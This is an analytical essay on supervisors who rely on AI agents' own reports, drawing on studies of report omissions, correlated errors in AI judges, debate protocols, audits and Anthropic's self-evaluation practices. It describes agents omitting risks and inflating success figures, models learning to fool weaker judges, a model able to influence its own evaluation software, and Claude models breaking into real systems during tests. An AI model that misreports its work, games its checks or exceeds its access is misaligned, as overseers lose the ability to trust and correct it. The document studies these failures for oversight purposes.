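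A critic could reply that the woman's deepest ends never changed, because she had wanted to avoid injury all along. Dewey accepted that people always hold some things dear while they deliberate, but thought they might question those things on another occasion. He also denied that people simply apply weights they already have. A man who usually buys cheap, hard-wearing suits may find, when he needs one for job interviews, that style matters more than he had supposed. He works out how much it matters by looking at actual suits and thinking about what he will use them for.

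The argument about supervisors holds even if Dewey's stronger claim is false and final ends never change. The director would still have to revise targets, priorities and constraints, and would still need evidence to do it well. If Dewey is right, a poor account from the agent could do even more harm, because it could also distort the director's view of what is worth wanting.

### What gets through to the supervisor

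In sole-source dependence, the supervisor by definition gets evidence only through the agent. This would do little harm if the agent passed on everything that mattered, or would do so when asked.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured how much coding agents' reports convey about the state of their work. They had agents work on 37 software problems and stopped each one at four points. They then used the full record to write questions about the state of the work, such as what had failed and what risks remained. Over 4,799 questions, a language model scored 52.0% when given only the agent's reports and 92.7% when given the full record.

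One agent working on Django, a toolkit for building websites, noticed that its change could cause trouble on sites with certain kinds of user account. Someone who changed their password and then opened the site on another device might get a server error instead of being logged out. The agent did not convey this risk in its progress reports. A supervisor who had asked for the change might have reconsidered it if they had known.

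Much of the missing information was important. Two AI models separately judged which of a sample of questions mattered for supervision, and on the questions both chose, the gap between reports and record was still 36 points. In just over half of the sampled losses, weighted by size, the report mentioned the topic but gave too little detail to answer the question. The study used AI readers and coding tasks, so a human supervisor of claims agents might do better or worse.

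Most encouragingly, the agents scored 93.6% when asked the same questions. They had left a great deal out of their reports but could supply it on request. So even a supervisor who depends entirely on the agent can get evidence against a goal by asking for it.

But the researchers had the full record when they wrote their questions. As Xu and colleagues put it, "a supervisor cannot investigate a failure they were never told occurred." A director who suspects nothing in particular can still ask a general question, such as what might be wrong with the present goal. This takes little effort and is worth doing regularly, but it may not be enough. The agents in the experiment had to assess the remaining risks in the last stage of each task, and the gap at that stage was still 35 points among 30 tasks they had completed successfully.

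Better writing would recover only part of the rest. Scores rose by about eight points when the reports were rewritten at the same length with the full record available.

### How a goal shapes the account of it

The current goal can affect the agent's account in several ways, not all of which involve flattery. The most ordinary is that the goal determines what the agent keeps track of. An agent told to settle claims within five days will record dates, but it has no reason to record whether claimants understood the letters. Even an honest agent may therefore have nothing to report when asked about this.

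The goal also affects what the agents' words mean. Passi and Singh point out that scientists may write that they "removed outliers", which hides their decisions about which measurements counted as errors. When the target is a percentage of claims settled, the word "settled" hides a similar decision about what counts as a settlement. At the claims office, the agents or their software made that decision.

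An agent's reports can also lean towards good news, because training for approval can reward reports of success, and success means meeting the goal that the supervisor set. When coding agents' work departs from the plan, their reports drift back towards it, though Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich stress that they measured this in the order of actions, not in the results.

But a goal can also make reports too pessimistic. Salespeople who expect a higher quota after a good year have a reason to hide how well they are doing, and staff who dislike a target may complain about it constantly. These complaints are biased, but a manager can still learn from them that something may be wrong with the goal. An AI agent that gains nothing from an easy target has no such reason to complain. Its developer could train it to object to bad goals, and some agents may already object when a goal is plainly harmful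 or impossible, but the claims director's goal is neither.

Some evidence against a goal will still usually reach the supervisor, especially if the agent cannot make any progress. Evidence that the office is falling a little short is less likely to do so, because a generous definition of what counts can make up the difference. Evidence that the office is hitting the target without doing any good is the least likely to reach them, because nothing about the goal prompts an agent to collect it. Evidence that the target is too low reaches the supervisor easily, since it is good news. A supervisor who revises goals based on such an account will therefore tend to tighten goals that should sometimes be loosened or replaced.

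### When the shortfall stops showing

Suppose the target settlement rate is 90%, the true rate is 70%, and the director will rethink the goal if the reported shortfall is more than ten points. If the report moves the rate a fraction *r* of the way from the truth to the target, the reported rate is 70 + 20*r* and the reported shortfall is 20 × (1 − *r*). The shortfall is more than ten points only if *r* is below 0.5, so a report that moves the rate at least halfway to the target prevents a revision.

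With *r* at 0.25, the director reads 75%, sees a 15-point shortfall and rethinks the goal, but with *r* at 0.75 they read 85%, see a five-point shortfall and keep it. In general, the director reacts only when the true shortfall exceeds 10/(1 − *r*) points. That threshold is ten points if the report is accurate and 40 if *r* is 0.75, in which case the true rate would have to fall below 50% before the director reacted.

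The director's response can then make the next report more misleading. Suppose *r* stays at 0.75 and the director raises the target by one point each quarter to keep up the pressure. Each rise leads the agents to wear down more claimants, which lowers the true rate by three points.

| Quarter | Target | True rate | Reported rate | Reported shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 85% | 5 points |
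| 3 | 92% | 64% | 85% | 7 points |
| 5 | 94% | 58% | 85% | 9 points |
| 7 | 96% | 52% | 85% | 11 points |

The reported rate stays at 85% throughout, because each increase in the target raises it by exactly as much as the worsening service lowers it. The director doesn't rethink the goal until the seventh quarter, and then only because the target has moved away from the steady 85%. They might well conclude that they had been too ambitious and go back to 90%. An accurate report would have shown a 20-point shortfall in the first quarter.

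As with agents that echo the director's opinion, a director who knew *r* could infer the truth from the report, but *r* is hard to learn without sometimes seeing the truth. If *r* is 1, knowing it would not help, because the report always equals the target.

Nobody has measured *r* for real agents. Coding agents' reports do drift towards plans, but this suggests at most that *r* may be above zero, because the drift is in the order of actions and not in a reported result. In the original claims office, the report gives 92% when the true figure is 77% and the target is 90%, so *r* is about 1.15, and whenever *r* is above 1 the report never shows a shortfall.

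### Finding out what one wants

People often discover what they want by looking at the results, but this report has so far assumed that the director already knows what they want and lacks only the facts.

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine experienced developers use EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks on a language model's output. In one task, the model picked out the names mentioned in tweets. The developers had to state their criteria and then grade the outputs as good or bad. Their criteria changed as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues named *criteria drift*.

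Some developers added criteria when they saw kinds of bad output they had not foreseen, and others reinterpreted the criteria they had. Two of them first required everything the model picked out to be a proper noun, but after seeing a range of results they wanted to require this of only most of it. Another noticed that the model sometimes kept the "#" in a hashtag and sometimes dropped it, turning "#Nike" into "Nike", and had to decide whether this was acceptable. This developer said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

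People need criteria to grade outputs, but they have to grade outputs to find their criteria. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have solved this problem. They compare setting criteria to the work of a court, whose standards never quite settle because new cases keep arriving.

People who supervise agents do the same. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study of the web-browsing agent Magentic-UI, several participants changed their goals after seeing partial or complete results. Some wanted extra dishes once they saw the menu. One ran into technical trouble on a restaurant's site and asked for a table comparing several sellers. Another asked for every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, got five out of six, and decided that five was "probably good enough".

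Changing one's mind like this does not always reflect learning. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that experts and lay users revised their criteria after reviewing outputs, but some of their earlier concerns faded as they did so. The paper suggests that the concrete examples may have narrowed people's attention, and raises the question of how much of the change was real discovery and how much was a reaction to the particular outputs they saw. The same question applies to settling for five recipes.

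The developers and the Magentic-UI participants could at least look at the outputs or the web pages. None of these studies compared them with people who read only summaries, but a summary would fairly clearly have hidden some questions from them. For example, a developer told that the model had extracted 94% of names correctly would not have had to consider the question about hashtags, because whoever calculated that figure would already have answered it.

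Similarly, a director who opened one of the 1,500 withdrawn files might read the fourth request for the same document and realise that they object to wearing people down. They may never have made this a goal because it had not occurred to them that anyone would do it. They cannot discover this objection from the monthly report. Reading the report can lead them to want other things, such as steadier weekly figures or for the slowest region to catch up, and they will refine their goals in those directions.

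Summaries can also show patterns that are not visible in single files. Nobody could tell from reading ten claims that storm damage takes twice as long in one region as in another. A director who wants to find out what they care about probably needs both summaries and files. But if the agents choose which files to show, they will influence which criteria the director discovers.

### Aspirations that follow reported success

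People adjust how much they want as well as what they want. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes people as looking for an option that is good enough, because finding the best one would take more knowledge and calculation than they have. Their standard for what is good enough, called the *aspiration level*, rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find.

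This is a sensible way to set targets without knowing in advance what is possible. A runner who beats 50 minutes over ten kilometres tries for 48, and one who keeps missing 50 tries for 52. The method works because runners can measure their times with a watch.

The director might follow a similar rule and set each new target three points above the last result. She would then raise the present target of 90% to 95% if she relied on the reported result of 92%, but lower it to 80% if she knew the true result was 77%. The veterans' service seems to have set its targets in much the same way when it cut them from 30 days to 14 and then to seven.

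Reported success can also stop people from looking for alternatives. Simon suggested that the more easily people find a satisfactory option, the fewer options they consider. A director who reads 92% has no reason to ask whether the form was confusing or whether five days was the wrong target, questions that a figure of 77% might have prompted.

Simon also noted that experience can change how much a person values an outcome, since people don't know how much they like cheese until they have eaten some. The director has never experienced what the claims office produces. Policyholders have, but the director learns what they think of it only if the agents pass that on.

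### The genie's preview

A careful director might try to avoid these mistakes by asking the agents beforehand what a new goal would lead to. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a version of this for what he called a *genie*, a very capable AI that carries out a broad command and then waits for the next one. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 15* explain that such a genie might offer a preview of what it will do. The person could then withdraw a command that would turn out badly.

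The preview is itself a report, so it has the same weaknesses as any other. According to the notes, the future is large and complicated compared with a short conversation, so the genie would have to summarise a great deal. If the genie has misunderstood what the person values, it may see no reason to mention the detail that would ruin the outcome. The preview helps most when the genie suspects that something might matter to the person but is not sure, because it can then describe the problem and ask.

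If the director asked what would happen under a 95% target, the agents might correctly predict that the office would close 300 more files on time with no extra staff. Unless they had some idea that the director would mind, they would not add that 300 more people would give up their claims. An agent that understood the director well enough to mention this might also have understood that it should not wear claimants down in the first place.

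Previews are still useful because they take little effort and may expose a misunderstanding before it does harm. An agent could also preview several goals together, which might suggest options the director had not thought of. But a director who checks a preview against the agents' next report, and reads that the office closed 300 more files on time as predicted, is relying on the agents for both the prediction and the result.

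### Two supervisors with the same values

Two claims directors, Anna and Ben, have the same priorities. Both want people to get what they are owed quickly, but would accept slower service to avoid wearing anybody down. They run identical offices, each with 7,700 claims settled in five days, 1,500 withdrawn and 800 still open. The only difference is that Anna's agents report the share of files closed, which is 92%, while Ben's agents list how the claims ended.

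After a year, Anna's goal is to settle 95% of claims within five days. Ben has dropped the five-day target and now requires his agents to decide 85% of claims within ten days, without asking for the same document twice. Each has revised the goal sensibly, given what they read. Urging Anna to be more compassionate would achieve nothing, because she is already as compassionate as Ben.

People inside one company can differ like this too. In his lecture, Simon described a study he and a colleague did of how business executives had interpreted the same written case. Sales and accounting executives thought the company's main problem was sales, while manufacturing executives thought it was internal organisation. The executives had spent their careers seeing different parts of a business.

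If Anna and Ben exchanged reports, Anna would probably abandon her goal at once. Ben would keep his, since he could see that Anna's 92% included the 1,500 withdrawals. There is good reason to think Ben's goal is better, because he would keep it after reading both reports. But he depends on his agents as much as Anna depends on hers, and he was lucky in what they listed. If they had wrongly refused 600 of the claims and listed them simply as refused, his goal would do nothing to correct the error.

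Anna's and Ben's values may also diverge. Dewey thought judging and acting change what people prize, as well as how they pursue it. Anna has spent a year acting on figures about speed and being pleased when they rose. After several more years, she may come to care about speed for its own sake. She and Ben would then have a real disagreement about values that began with the layout of a monthly report.

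## What counts as independent evidence

If the claims director hired an auditor to count every file marked as settled in the case software, even a perfect count would give the agents' figure of 92%, because the software marks withdrawn claims as settled. A careless clerk who counted payments and refusal letters instead, and overlooked one in ten, would find 6,930 of the 7,700 and put the settlement rate at 69%. That is eight points too low, but it would be enough to show the director that 92% was badly wrong.

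*Independent evidence* is evidence whose errors neither come from the errors in the report nor tend to occur alongside them. What matters is how well a check works in the cases where the report has already failed:

share of faults that escape both = share that escape the report × share of those that also escape the check

A check can be generally accurate and still do badly here. The auditor never misread a file but missed all 1,500 withdrawals.

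Two sources can share errors because they use the same records, as the agents and the auditor did, or because they judge things the same way, as two people who trained together might. An auditor from another firm would have had different habits of judgment but read the same records. Independence also depends on the question. Bank records show whether money left the account, but not whether the policyholder should have received more.

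### Execution logs

When an agent reports a test it never ran, the report does not add the test to the log of its actions. Few supervisors will read a whole log, but a simple program can search one. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich searched 355,942 logged actions for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents, and found 1,148 (0.3%).

The director could similarly list every claim on which the agents asked for the same document more than twice. That list would probably include many of the 1,500. The director has to think of asking for it, but does not rely on the agents for the answer.

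A log records actions but contains little information about their results. It would show that the agents sent a fourth request at 10:03, but not that the policyholder was in hospital. If the agents closed a withdrawn claim under the code "settled", the log would record that code. Agents can also affect what gets logged, as in the example of the installer that discarded its own error messages.

Supervisors who find a log too long may ask another AI to read it. But Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had to set aside the verdicts of a model that accepted 37 of the 63 claims their human reader found unsupported.

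### Random audits

If a share *p* of all cases is faulty, a random sample of *n* cases will include at least one faulty case with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of cases at fault | Sample of 20 | Sample of 100 | Sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 26% |

Withdrawals make up 15% of the director's claims, so a sample of 20 has a 96% chance of including at least one. Twenty cases reveal about as much about a million claims as about 10,000, so auditing an agent takes little work even when the agent handles a great many claims.

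A sample with no faults is weaker evidence than people tend to assume. If 14% of cases were faulty, a random sample of 20 would still contain no faulty cases about one time in twenty. Ruling out a fault rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 randomly chosen cases, all fault-free.

These figures are valid only if the sample is drawn from all the claims. Suppose the director asks the agents for a list of claims that ended in a decision, and they supply the 7,700 they paid or refused. The list is accurate, but no sample from it will contain any of the 1,500 withdrawn claims. The director needs a list that the agents do not keep, such as the reference numbers the phone system issues when people first report a loss. The auditor also needs evidence other than the agents' case notes.

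### A second AI

Having a second AI review the work is much easier than telephoning policyholders. Suppose the work contains 100 faults and each of two AI reviewers misses 20. If their errors are independent, the second reviewer will miss 20% of the 20 faults that the first missed, so four will escape both. But if the second misses 70% of those 20, 14 will escape both. The second reviewer would still miss only 20 overall if it missed just six of the 80 faults that the first caught, so testing each reviewer separately would not reveal that their errors are correlated.

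In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by one model. In one run, a fresh session of the same model found 56 of the errors, and a model from another company found 64. The other company's model missed 57% of all the errors but 69% of those the fresh session had missed. Together they found 85, whereas two independent reviewers with the same success rates would have found about 96.

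Using a different model still helped, since two reviews by the original model found only 64. But two reviews by the other company's model did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so that model may simply have been the better reviewer. An automatic matcher identified which errors each review had found, and nobody checked its output by hand.

Larger studies suggest that language models often share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different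 companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, after adjusting for accurate models' tendency to agree more often. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

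Two studies from 2026 estimate how many independent opinions a panel of AI judges is worth. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the usual formula is

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number of independent judges is *n* when the judges' errors are unrelated and one when they always coincide. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges at that correlation would never raise the effective number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time.

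The problem persists in newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two answers 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

Some of this overlap comes from the questions. People are also drawn to certain wrong answers, so random choice is a harsh standard of comparison. Kohli allowed for this by grouping items by how much people disagreed about them, and found that difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall. Kohli estimated that human panels were about twice as independent as the models. But the answer key was the majority view of 100 people, which probably makes the human panels look better than they are.

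A supervisor could look for reviewers that differ more. Hossain and colleagues found that small open models shared few errors with the leading ones. Adding five of them to a panel of six leading models doubled its effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the enlarged panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Adding independent reviewers helps little if they are often wrong. Similarly, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models gave the right answer, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, less than the best single model (90.5%).

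Varying how the models work can also help. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models turned descriptions of programs into precise specifications. When the models used two formal languages instead of one, the rate at which they agreed on the same wrong meaning fell from 25.2% to 21.9% on one set of tasks and from 10.1% to 5.7% on another.

At the claims office, the director would probably gain more by giving the second AI different records than by using a different model. A copy of the same model could catch the withdrawals if it counted payments and refusal letters, while the best model from a rival company would miss them if it had only a column headed "settled".

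### Complaints that bypass the agents

The people whose claims the agents handle know things that none of these records contain. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways for a legislature to oversee government agencies. It can send out "police patrols", which check a sample of an agency's work for violations, as an auditor does. Or it can set up "fire alarms", rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy.

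McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly preferred fire alarms to patrols, and that the many scholars who thought it had neglected oversight were wrong. Patrols spend much of their time on decisions that harmed nobody, and they miss most violations because they see only a small sample. With fire alarms, the people who were harmed do most of the searching.

Complaints can alert a director even if very few people make them. If each of the 1,500 people who gave up had a one in 500 chance of complaining, there would be a 95% chance of at least one complaint. But if the insurer's AI agents answer the post, they will receive any letter complaining about them and may file it as correspondence on a closed claim. The director therefore needs a route that bypasses the agents, such as a telephone line that a person answers, or copies of complaints made to the regulator.

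One complaint letter among 10,000 claims does not show how common the problem is, and it is easy to dismiss as bad luck. Complaints also come from an unrepresentative group. A policyholder who gave up at the fourth request for a document may also be put off by a complaints form. One whose claim the agents wrongly refused may believe the refusal was correct, and one whom they overpaid has no reason to object. Complaints are therefore more useful for deciding what to audit than as a substitute for an audit.

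### Reporters with opposite interests

A supervisor could also create critics by setting interested reporters against each other. Milgrom and Roberts studied this in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, assuming that reporters, like Milgrom's salesman, may withhold facts but cannot misstate them. If the reporters' interests are opposed strongly enough, at least one of them will want to reveal any fact that another wants to hide. The reader then needs much less skill, and much less prior knowledge of what the reporters might be hiding. Competition alone does not guarantee that a naive reader learns the truth, because all the reporters may want to hide the same fact.

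The insurer could, for example, give a second agent the goal of finding policyholders who never got an answer. That agent would have a reason to show the director the 1,500 withdrawals that the claims agents left out, but it would need access to records that reveal them. The director would also need a way to check its findings, because AI agents, unlike Milgrom and Roberts's reporters, can misstate facts.

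In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this kind of contest as a way to supervise AI. Two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making statements, and a human judge decides which wins. The proposal rests on the claim that when neither system can do better by changing its strategy alone, both will try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

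Recent results depend heavily on the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about scientific and technical developments that few of them knew, and arranged for about half to start with a false belief. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single AI adviser that argued for one answer brought no improvement (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Part of the rise may come from the low starting point, since guessing would have scored 50%. With AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

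*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests why some AI judges benefit from debate and others do not. One model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged. Debate helped in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's argument instead of just summarising it.

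In the other two pairings, having a critic made the judge less careful. Without a critic, one judge worked through the answer itself in 67–82% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, compared with 16–31% with a critic. Elasky and colleagues also found that a single criticism provided nearly all the benefit, so a supervisor may not need a full debate.

Critics can also learn to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its answers. The model gradually learned to get wrong answers past the judge, but adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. In early experiments, however, critics with no length limit won almost every time because the judge favoured long arguments, so the researchers had to limit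 criticisms to 150 words or fewer.

Weak judges may do better when the two systems collaborate instead of debating. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had the two systems settle their disagreement step by step. This beat debate by 6.3% with the weakest judges, but did slightly worse than debate with stronger ones.

The judges in the programming, logic and mathematics experiments could see the whole problem, whereas the director cannot see the claims. In an earlier experiment that Carro and colleagues cite, debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, which is somewhat encouraging. But if one agent told the director that a policyholder had lost interest and another said she had given up in despair, the director could only guess who was right from how well they argued, or telephone the policyholder. The debate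 would have helped the director decide which policyholders to telephone.

### Stating what would have changed the choice

Another proposal is to make the agent's own explanations testable. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) distinguishes language that gets people to act from language that helps them understand, and worries about explanations that seem to help people understand but serve only to win approval. He proposes that for every consequential choice, the agent state the condition under which it would have chosen differently, in a form that someone else can test.

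For example, the claims agents might record that they asked for a second copy of a repair invoice because the first was unreadable, and that they would have paid if it had been legible. For each choice, Lumbroso suggests recording the options, the recommendation, the reasons for it, the agent's confidence, and what would change the recommendation.

An agent can invent a condition, so Lumbroso adds a test. A second reader, who took no part in the work, sees only the record and predicts what the agent would do if some detail changed. Someone then gives the original task to a fresh run of the same model, once unchanged and once with that detail changed. If the reader predicts that a legible invoice would lead to payment, but the model still asks for another copy, the stated condition may not have affected the decision, or the record may have left out some other reason. The reader should also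 try a change that ought not to matter, such as a different surname for the policyholder.

This test avoids the circularity of asking an agent to vouch for itself, because somebody else chooses the case in which the agent has to behave as its record implies. But it tests only whether the record predicts the agent's behavior. An agent that consistently asked for documents it did not need could pass every time. The test would also miss a choice that the agent never recorded, such as counting withdrawals as settlements.

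If the second reader is an AI similar to the agent, it might predict the agent's behaviour correctly by predicting what it would do itself, whatever the record contained. A fair test would therefore need a comparison with readers who had not seen the record. Lumbroso acknowledges that nobody has compared his records with the work and its evidence alone, and that he has not yet run the test on any case.

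He describes three projects in which he delegated work to AI systems in this way, including a mobile app written in a programming language he did not know. He offers them as illustrations and notes that a skilled person might have done as well without the method. His experience also shows how easily the requirement turns into form-filling. When he audited ten statements that were meant to say what would change a decision, all ten gave the consequences of being wrong instead.

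### Why a small check can be enough

A director who verified every claim independently would be doing the office's work twice.

A small amount of independent evidence can correct a much larger amount of dependent evidence. Suppose the director telephones 100 people chosen at random from the 9,200 whose claims the agents count as settled, and 84 confirm that they got a decision. The director can then multiply the reported 92% by 0.84 and estimate the true rate at about 77%, give or take about seven points, which is precise enough to reject the 92% figure. At ten minutes a call, one person could check the agents' report on 10,000 claims in about two working days. The report also becomes more useful, because the director knows roughly how far to trust it.

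With human staff, spot checks also improve the files that nobody checks, since any file might be checked. It is less clear that they would have this effect on AI agents, which may not care about being caught. In Advani's customer-service tests, agents seldom made false claims of success when the customer could check the result, but the tests covered only one kind of task. Developers could probably strengthen this effect by using spot-check results in training, so that agents learn from outcomes as well as from how their reports read.

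This works only if the agents cannot tell which claims the director will check. Otherwise the sample shows only how they handle claims they expect to be checked. The caller also has to ask the right question and be able to judge the answer. If the agents had wrongly refused 600 claims, 100 calls would almost certainly reach some of the affected claimants, but those claimants would truthfully confirm that they had received a decision. Only someone who knew the policy terms and had the original documents could tell that the decision was wrong.

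Sampling is also poor protection against rare disasters. If the agents pay $2 million to a fraudster on one of 10,000 claims, a monthly sample of 100 has a 1% chance of including it. The insurer would do better to have its bank hold any payment above $50,000 until a person has spoken to the policyholder.

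## AI companies that measure their models with those models

AI companies face a version of the claims director's problem because they increasingly use their models to help test those same models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has written about this practice and let outsiders examine some of the results. The company is the supervisor, the Claude models are the agents, and the domain includes what the models can do and the research that goes into their successors. Anthropic uses the test results to decide whether to release a model, what safeguards it needs and how fast to proceed.

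### The model that debugged its own tests

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic used the model extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of the model's *System Card* (2026), a document of more than 200 pages about its abilities and safety.

Anthropic wrote that a model with harmful goals could influence the software meant to measure its capabilities. The company accepted this risk because it thought models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous goals that they pursued coherently, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. It also warned that teams on tight schedules may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

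The second reason depends on how good the tests are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of harmful goals was 5% before testing, and that sound tests would miss them 20% of the time. A clean result would lower the chance to about 1%. But if a model with such goals could influence the tests so that they missed them 80% of the time, a clean result would lower it only to about 4%, and nearly all the reassurance would have to come from the first reason. This problem arises only if the tests ran on software that the model had worked on.

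A model can also distort a test without having goals. If Opus 4.6 had fixed a crash in a way that counted unfinished attempts as failures, it would have looked less capable than it was, and so less in need of safeguards. A tired engineer could make the same mistake, and neither of Anthropic's reasons covers ordinary mistakes like this.

The main decision was whether Opus 4.6 needed stronger safeguards. Anthropic's policy requires them for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic had set benchmark scores below which it could easily rule out this ability, and Opus 4.6 roughly reached them. The test results therefore went against the company's preferred answer to some extent.

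Anthropic then relied mainly on its staff's impressions of the model and on a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher with current or near-future tools, though some thought it would already be close if it had powerful enough software around it. These judgments did not depend on the test software, but the survey was small. If one in six employees had disagreed, a random sample of 16 would still have included none of them about one time in twenty.

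METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, made similar criticisms of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which also used a staff survey. METR (2026) thought the survey was weak evidence about risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

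In Anthropic's defence, it did not rely on the survey alone. A model over the threshold would have needed both a security standard, which Anthropic already applied to Opus 4.6, and a written case that Anthropic had addressed the risks from misaligned goals. Anthropic prepared a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted report and found its evidence generally clear. When a measurement is this doubtful, it makes sense to choose precautions that would still be adequate if it were wrong.

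Some of the other evidence came from outside Anthropic. The ARC Prize Foundation scored Opus 4.6 on reasoning puzzles that it keeps private, and the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research contributed to the alignment assessment. Anthropic ran the rest of the tests itself, except where it named another tester.

### Who led the research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The 26% figure is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

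Such a rater could make two kinds of mistake. It could credit Claude with work that a person led, or credit a person with work that Claude led. Writing *t* for the true share, *s* for the fraction of Claude-led work that the rater recognises and *f* for the fraction of human-led work that it wrongly credits to Claude,

measured share = *t* × *s* + (1 − *t*) × *f*

If *s* were 0.9 and *f* were 0.1, a measured share of 26% would mean a true share of 20%.

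The February figure makes an *f* of 0.1 unlikely, however. If the rater had wrongly credited Claude with a tenth of the work that people led, the figure would have been about 10% even if Claude had led nothing, but it was less than 1%. So if neither the rater nor the kind of material it read changed between February and August, false credit accounts for at most about one point of the 26. The rise is therefore better evidence than a single figure would be.

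Both conditions could fail, though. A newer model might rate the same work differently. If the ratings drew on accounts that Claude wrote, they could rise because Claude had started describing its own part more fully. Anthropic could test this by choosing 200 pieces of work at random and asking the people involved who had led each one, without showing them the model's rating. That would give an estimate to within about six percentage points. Staff might exaggerate their own part, but they would remember things that the model had not written down.

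They would also have to agree on what "led" means. If a researcher chooses a question, Claude designs and runs the experiment, and the researcher interprets the result, either could count as having led the work. As with "settled" at the claims office, the figure depends heavily on who applies the definition.

Another internal experiment measured Claude against human judgment. Anthropic compared the next step Claude proposed at difficult moments in real research sessions with the one a researcher chose. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The increase is consistent with Claude taking on more of the research, but does not show how much.

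No release depended on the 26% figure. Anthropic published it to inform the public and governments while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for AI companies to slow down together. The figure doesn't measure how much faster the company is moving. If Claude's 26% came on top of what people would have done anyway, the company would be doing about 1.35 times as much work (1/0.74). The speedup could be much larger if Claude also helped with the other 74%, or smaller if Claude led mostly unimportant work.

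Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several organisations monitor such figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The evaluators could check the ratings against the work itself.

### What people have no time to read

The best argument for using Claude to measure Claude is that people could not do all the measuring themselves. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents.

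An investigation shows why Anthropic needs its models' help and what can go wrong with it. On 30 July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty set-up had given them access.

Anthropic found these cybersecurity incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It used AI agents for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while assembling material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

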